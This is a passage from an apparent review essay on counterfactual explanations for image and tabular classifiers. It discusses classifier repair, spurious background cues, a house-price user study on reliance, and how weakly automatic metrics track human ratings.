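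The reported numbers are also somewhat inconsistent. FastDiME removed about 76% of the errors on the squares in the 2025 study but only 8.8% in January 2026, although both studies started from a classifier with 51.1% accuracy. For hair colour, Bender and Morik list an accuracy of 74.3% before repair and 78.3% after DiDAE, which would mean that about 16% of the errors were removed. The reported 20.4% fits a starting accuracy of 72.7%, the figure in the 2025 study.

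They also repaired a simple classifier built on the image codes of CLIP, a model that matches photographs with text. Training on counterfactuals raised its accuracy on hair colour from 55.0% to 72.3%. Deleting the unwanted direction from the codes, which needs no new images, raised it to 66.8%. As with the follicles, the simpler repair gave much of the improvement, but it required knowing what to remove.

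Human attention may be a tighter limit than computing time. A teacher who judged 10 counterfactuals for each of 20 components in each of 5 classifiers would make 1,000 judgements. Bender and Morik reduce this to 20 by grouping the counterfactuals by component, so that the teacher judges each component once. The grouping relies on each component having one consistent meaning.

### Errors that counterfactuals exposed but nobody repaired

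More often, researchers find an error and stop there. Augustin and colleagues used DiG-IN, their text-guided generator, to study why CLIP labelled 14% of the test photographs of viaducts as "steel arch bridge". In the counterfactuals that CLIP labelled correctly, the shape of the arch had changed, which suggests that CLIP separates the two classes by shape rather than material. Counting which classes CLIP confuses would have revealed the error, but the counterfactuals also pointed to a possible cause, which researchers could test with photographs of stone and steel bridges that have similar arches.

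A counterfactual search can also target a single neuron, looking for images that raise or lower its activity. Earlier work had labelled one neuron as a misleading cue for fiddler crabs. When the search reduced that neuron's activity in a photograph of a crab, the sand disappeared, the crab stayed almost the same, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" fell from 0.93 to 0.04. In another test, changing the surface of the water around an alligator raised the confidence in "great white shark" from 0.09 to 0.41, with the alligator still in view. These edits show how strongly a background can affect the output, although the sand may not have been the only thing that changed.

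An earlier paper, *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools* (Casper and colleagues, 2022), proposes using attacks that people can recognise to find out what a network responds to. Augustin and colleagues describe the method as building a patch, either directly from pixels or by a restricted attack on an image generator's internal code, and pasting it into a photograph. They object that the result usually looks unrealistic because the patch doesn't fit the scene. This matters less to a developer than to a patient, because a patch with a recognisable object on it can still suggest an association to test. DiG-IN changes the whole image instead, which makes the picture look more natural but lets the generator add more content of its own.

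Counterfactuals can also reveal faults in a data set. In *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, Baia and Cavallaro (2025) explained why a classifier labelled photographs as private. Their method, which isn't an attack, removes concepts such as "license" or "patient" from the image's code and checks whether the output changes. On one widely used data set, the explanations mostly involved nudity and intimate moments, while on another they also involved documents, cars and phones. A classifier trained on the first might therefore fail to label a photograph of a passport as private. Baia and Cavallaro did not retrain a classifier to test this, and looking through a sample of the private photographs might have shown the same imbalance.

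### A test with house prices

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether explanations help people who use a model's predictions. They asked 236 online participants to estimate house prices with help from a model that used ten features, such as living area and year of construction. Each participant was in one of four conditions:

- no explanation
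- scores showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction
- a single counterfactual, with the feature values at which the model would predict a price 50,000 lower
- a counterfactual that gave a range for each feature

For example, a single counterfactual might name a living area of 95 square metres, and the other kind a range of 90 to 100. The experiment had three parts:

1. In 20 trials, participants saw a house, the model's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price.
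2. In another 20, they saw only the house and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. They received the correct answers and the explanation afterwards.
3. In the last 30, they chose whether to rely on the model or on their own estimate. Half of these trials hid three of the ten features. Smaller errors gave a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

In the first part, participants who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than those who saw no explanation. Single counterfactuals (*p* = 0.079) and contribution scores (*p* = 0.163) had no significant effect. In the second part, none of the explanations significantly improved people's estimates of either the price or the model's prediction. In the third, people who had seen ranges relied on the model significantly more often than those without explanations, but only when all the features were visible.

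The results don't support the abstract's claim that ranges were clearly superior to the other explanations, because the differences between the types of explanation were not statistically significant. In the first part, the estimated effects of ranges and single counterfactuals were fairly close (−0.164 and −0.123 in standardised units), although only one was statistically significant. A larger study might find that both help or that neither does.

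### Reliance and understanding

Röber and colleagues treat smaller errors in the first part of the study as a sign that people understood the model. But participants could see the model's prediction while they made their estimates. In the last part, people generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the model, so someone who copied the prediction in the first part would have done well. Ranges could therefore have reduced errors there by making people trust the model more, without improving their understanding of it.

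The second part is a better test of understanding because it hid the prediction and asked people to work it out. Performance did not improve there, which suggests that the ranges mainly changed how people used a prediction they could see.

Greater reliance can still be useful. Suppose a model values 80 of 100 houses accurately and a buyer manages only 60. The buyer would do better by always following the model, even without understanding it. A buyer who understood the model could also recognise and overrule some of its 20 mistakes. If the model were right only 40 times, an explanation that made the buyer always follow it would be harmful. Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, and they acknowledge that doing so is necessary to tell whether the extra trust was justified.

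The study has other limits. The participants were paid crowd-workers who were not buying a house, and the task was long and fairly complex. Men made larger errors than women and relied on the model less often, and none of the recorded background variables explained the difference.

### Earlier studies

Several earlier experiments found that single counterfactuals improve understanding. The most relevant result, as Choudhury and colleagues summarise it, comes from two experiments by Warren, Byrne and Keane (2023) with more than 330 participants. Counterfactuals helped people predict the system's outputs better than causal explanations or no explanation did. Explanations that changed only categories, such as the type of employment, were easier to interpret than those that mixed categories and numbers. The house-price explanations mixed the two, used ten features and had an output that could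 take any value, which may be one reason single counterfactuals helped so little there.

Other studies found that understanding and satisfaction do not always increase together. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two examples. In an experiment by Wang and Yin, counterfactuals helped people predict a model's decisions but did not reliably increase their trust in it. Van der Waa and colleagues found more trust and satisfaction but no significant improvement in prediction. Hong and Roth's test of language-model explanations similarly found that people's confidence rose far more than their accuracy.

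The evidence therefore suggests only that counterfactuals can help people predict a model's outputs on some tasks, particularly those with few features and simple outputs. A good result on one task is weak evidence that counterfactuals will help on another, and users may be satisfied with an explanation even if they learned nothing from it.

### What people prefer

Distance and the number of changed features, which researchers often minimise, are imperfect guides to which advice people would choose. In the loan study by Choudhury and colleagues, 41 participants first compared 25 pairs of recommendations, and the team used these comparisons to estimate how hard each person found each kind of change. In a second session, participants chose between the closest recommendation by ordinary distance and the closest when changes were weighted by how hard that person found them. They chose the personalised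 recommendation 80.2% of the time.

Participants also had firm limits. One would not consider a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments, and another ruled out raising their income by more than 20%. Participants chose the rounded and exact versions of the figures about equally often.

The team's model of these choices predicted 27 out of 32 correctly, but this 84% accuracy is much less certain than it sounds. The team had used the same study to design the model, and even if the 32 choices were independent, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 95%. The result for personal weights rests on far more choices and is more convincing. It required an hour-long interview with each person, but a lender could get much of the benefit by asking applicants which changes they would rule out.

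Preference studies of image counterfactuals mostly measure how convincing a picture looks. Augustin and colleagues asked people to compare counterfactuals from DiG-IN with those from DVCE, their earlier method.

| Judgement | DiG-IN | DVCE |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 76.0% | 40.4% |
| Meaningful features of the target class | 81.3% | 63.7% |
| Changes mainly the object itself | 89.1% | 73.8% |
| Better overall | 59.5% | 18.1% |

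The remaining 22.5% of overall judgements were ties. DiG-IN makes better-looking pictures, but the questions did not test whether people who had seen the pictures could predict the classifier's outputs. The third question also favours methods that leave the background unchanged, which makes it a poor test of explanations for a classifier that relies on the background.

### Automatic measures against human ratings

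According to a 2021 review that Choudhury and colleagues cite, only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods included any evaluation by users, and 7% used such an evaluation to compare methods. Studies without user evaluation depend on automatic measures, so it matters whether these agree with human judgement.

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared metrics directly with users' ratings. They generated counterfactuals for three classifiers, which predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. They chose 85 of the valid counterfactuals, and 167 participants rated how accurate, understandable, plausible, detailed and satisfying each one was. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

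The team then computed seven automatic measures for each counterfactual, including its distance from the original, the number of changed features and its distance from the training data. Only one was significantly correlated with the combined rating across all 85. This was the *trust score*, which despite its name involves no human judgement:

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest examples of any other class}}{\text{distance to the nearest examples of the predicted class}}$$

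A counterfactual that lies 2 units from real examples of its new class and 6 units from those of the closest other class has a trust score of 3. The correlation between trust score and ratings was 0.31, so the trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were all between -0.1 and 0.1.

The pattern also varied by data set. For mushrooms, several measures, including distance and the number of changed features, correlated negatively with ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, the significant correlations were mostly positive, and for heart disease no correlations were significant.

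Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity. This inference is uncertain because participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper does not say that the team reversed it. If they didn't, a negative correlation would mean that people preferred larger changes. The overall correlations are weak either way, but any advice about what people prefer depends on the direction of the scale.

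The study could also have missed real relationships. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per data set, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 and a smaller chance of detecting weaker ones. It also computed 126 correlations within the data sets, and about six of them would appear significant by chance if no measure were related to any rating.

Combining the measures did not help. The team tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and most of the resulting models predicted the ratings of new counterfactuals worse than guessing the average rating. The best model for satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations used three measures and explained 33% of the variation. Using more than three or four measures made predictions worse. The poor predictions may partly reflect the difficulty of fitting models to so few examples, so they don't prove that the measures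 contain no useful information.

People's own ratings of specific qualities predict satisfaction much better. Domnich and colleagues analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals from 206 people, 10 of whom they excluded for failing quality checks. The best predictors of overall satisfaction were whether the suggested changes seemed feasible and whether people believed they would work. The other ratings alone still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. The ratings probably agree partly because someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything. Raters with medical or machine-learning experience also judged differently from the rest, so a method tuned to please crowd-workers might not suit doctors.

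### What a ranking can establish

An automatic measure can be a good guide for a purpose if someone has tested it for that purpose. In Bender and Morik's results for hair colour, the five methods rank in the same order by confirmed flips as by gain, so a developer who went by confirmed flips would have chosen the best one for repair. The sizes of the differences were misleading, because SCE had more than three times as many confirmed flips as ACE but a gain only 3.5 points higher. An ordinary flip rate might have been a worse guide, since it also counts flips caused by adversarial noise.

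No comparable evidence supports ranking methods by automatic measures when the explanations are for people. Checking validity is still essential, because advice that doesn't change the model's output is wrong. A lender could also use distance and sparsity to discard absurd recommendations. But if one valid method makes changes 10% smaller than another, current studies give little reason to expect that applicants will understand its advice better or prefer it. A paper that claims its method helps users needs to test this by having users predict an output or choose between recommendations.
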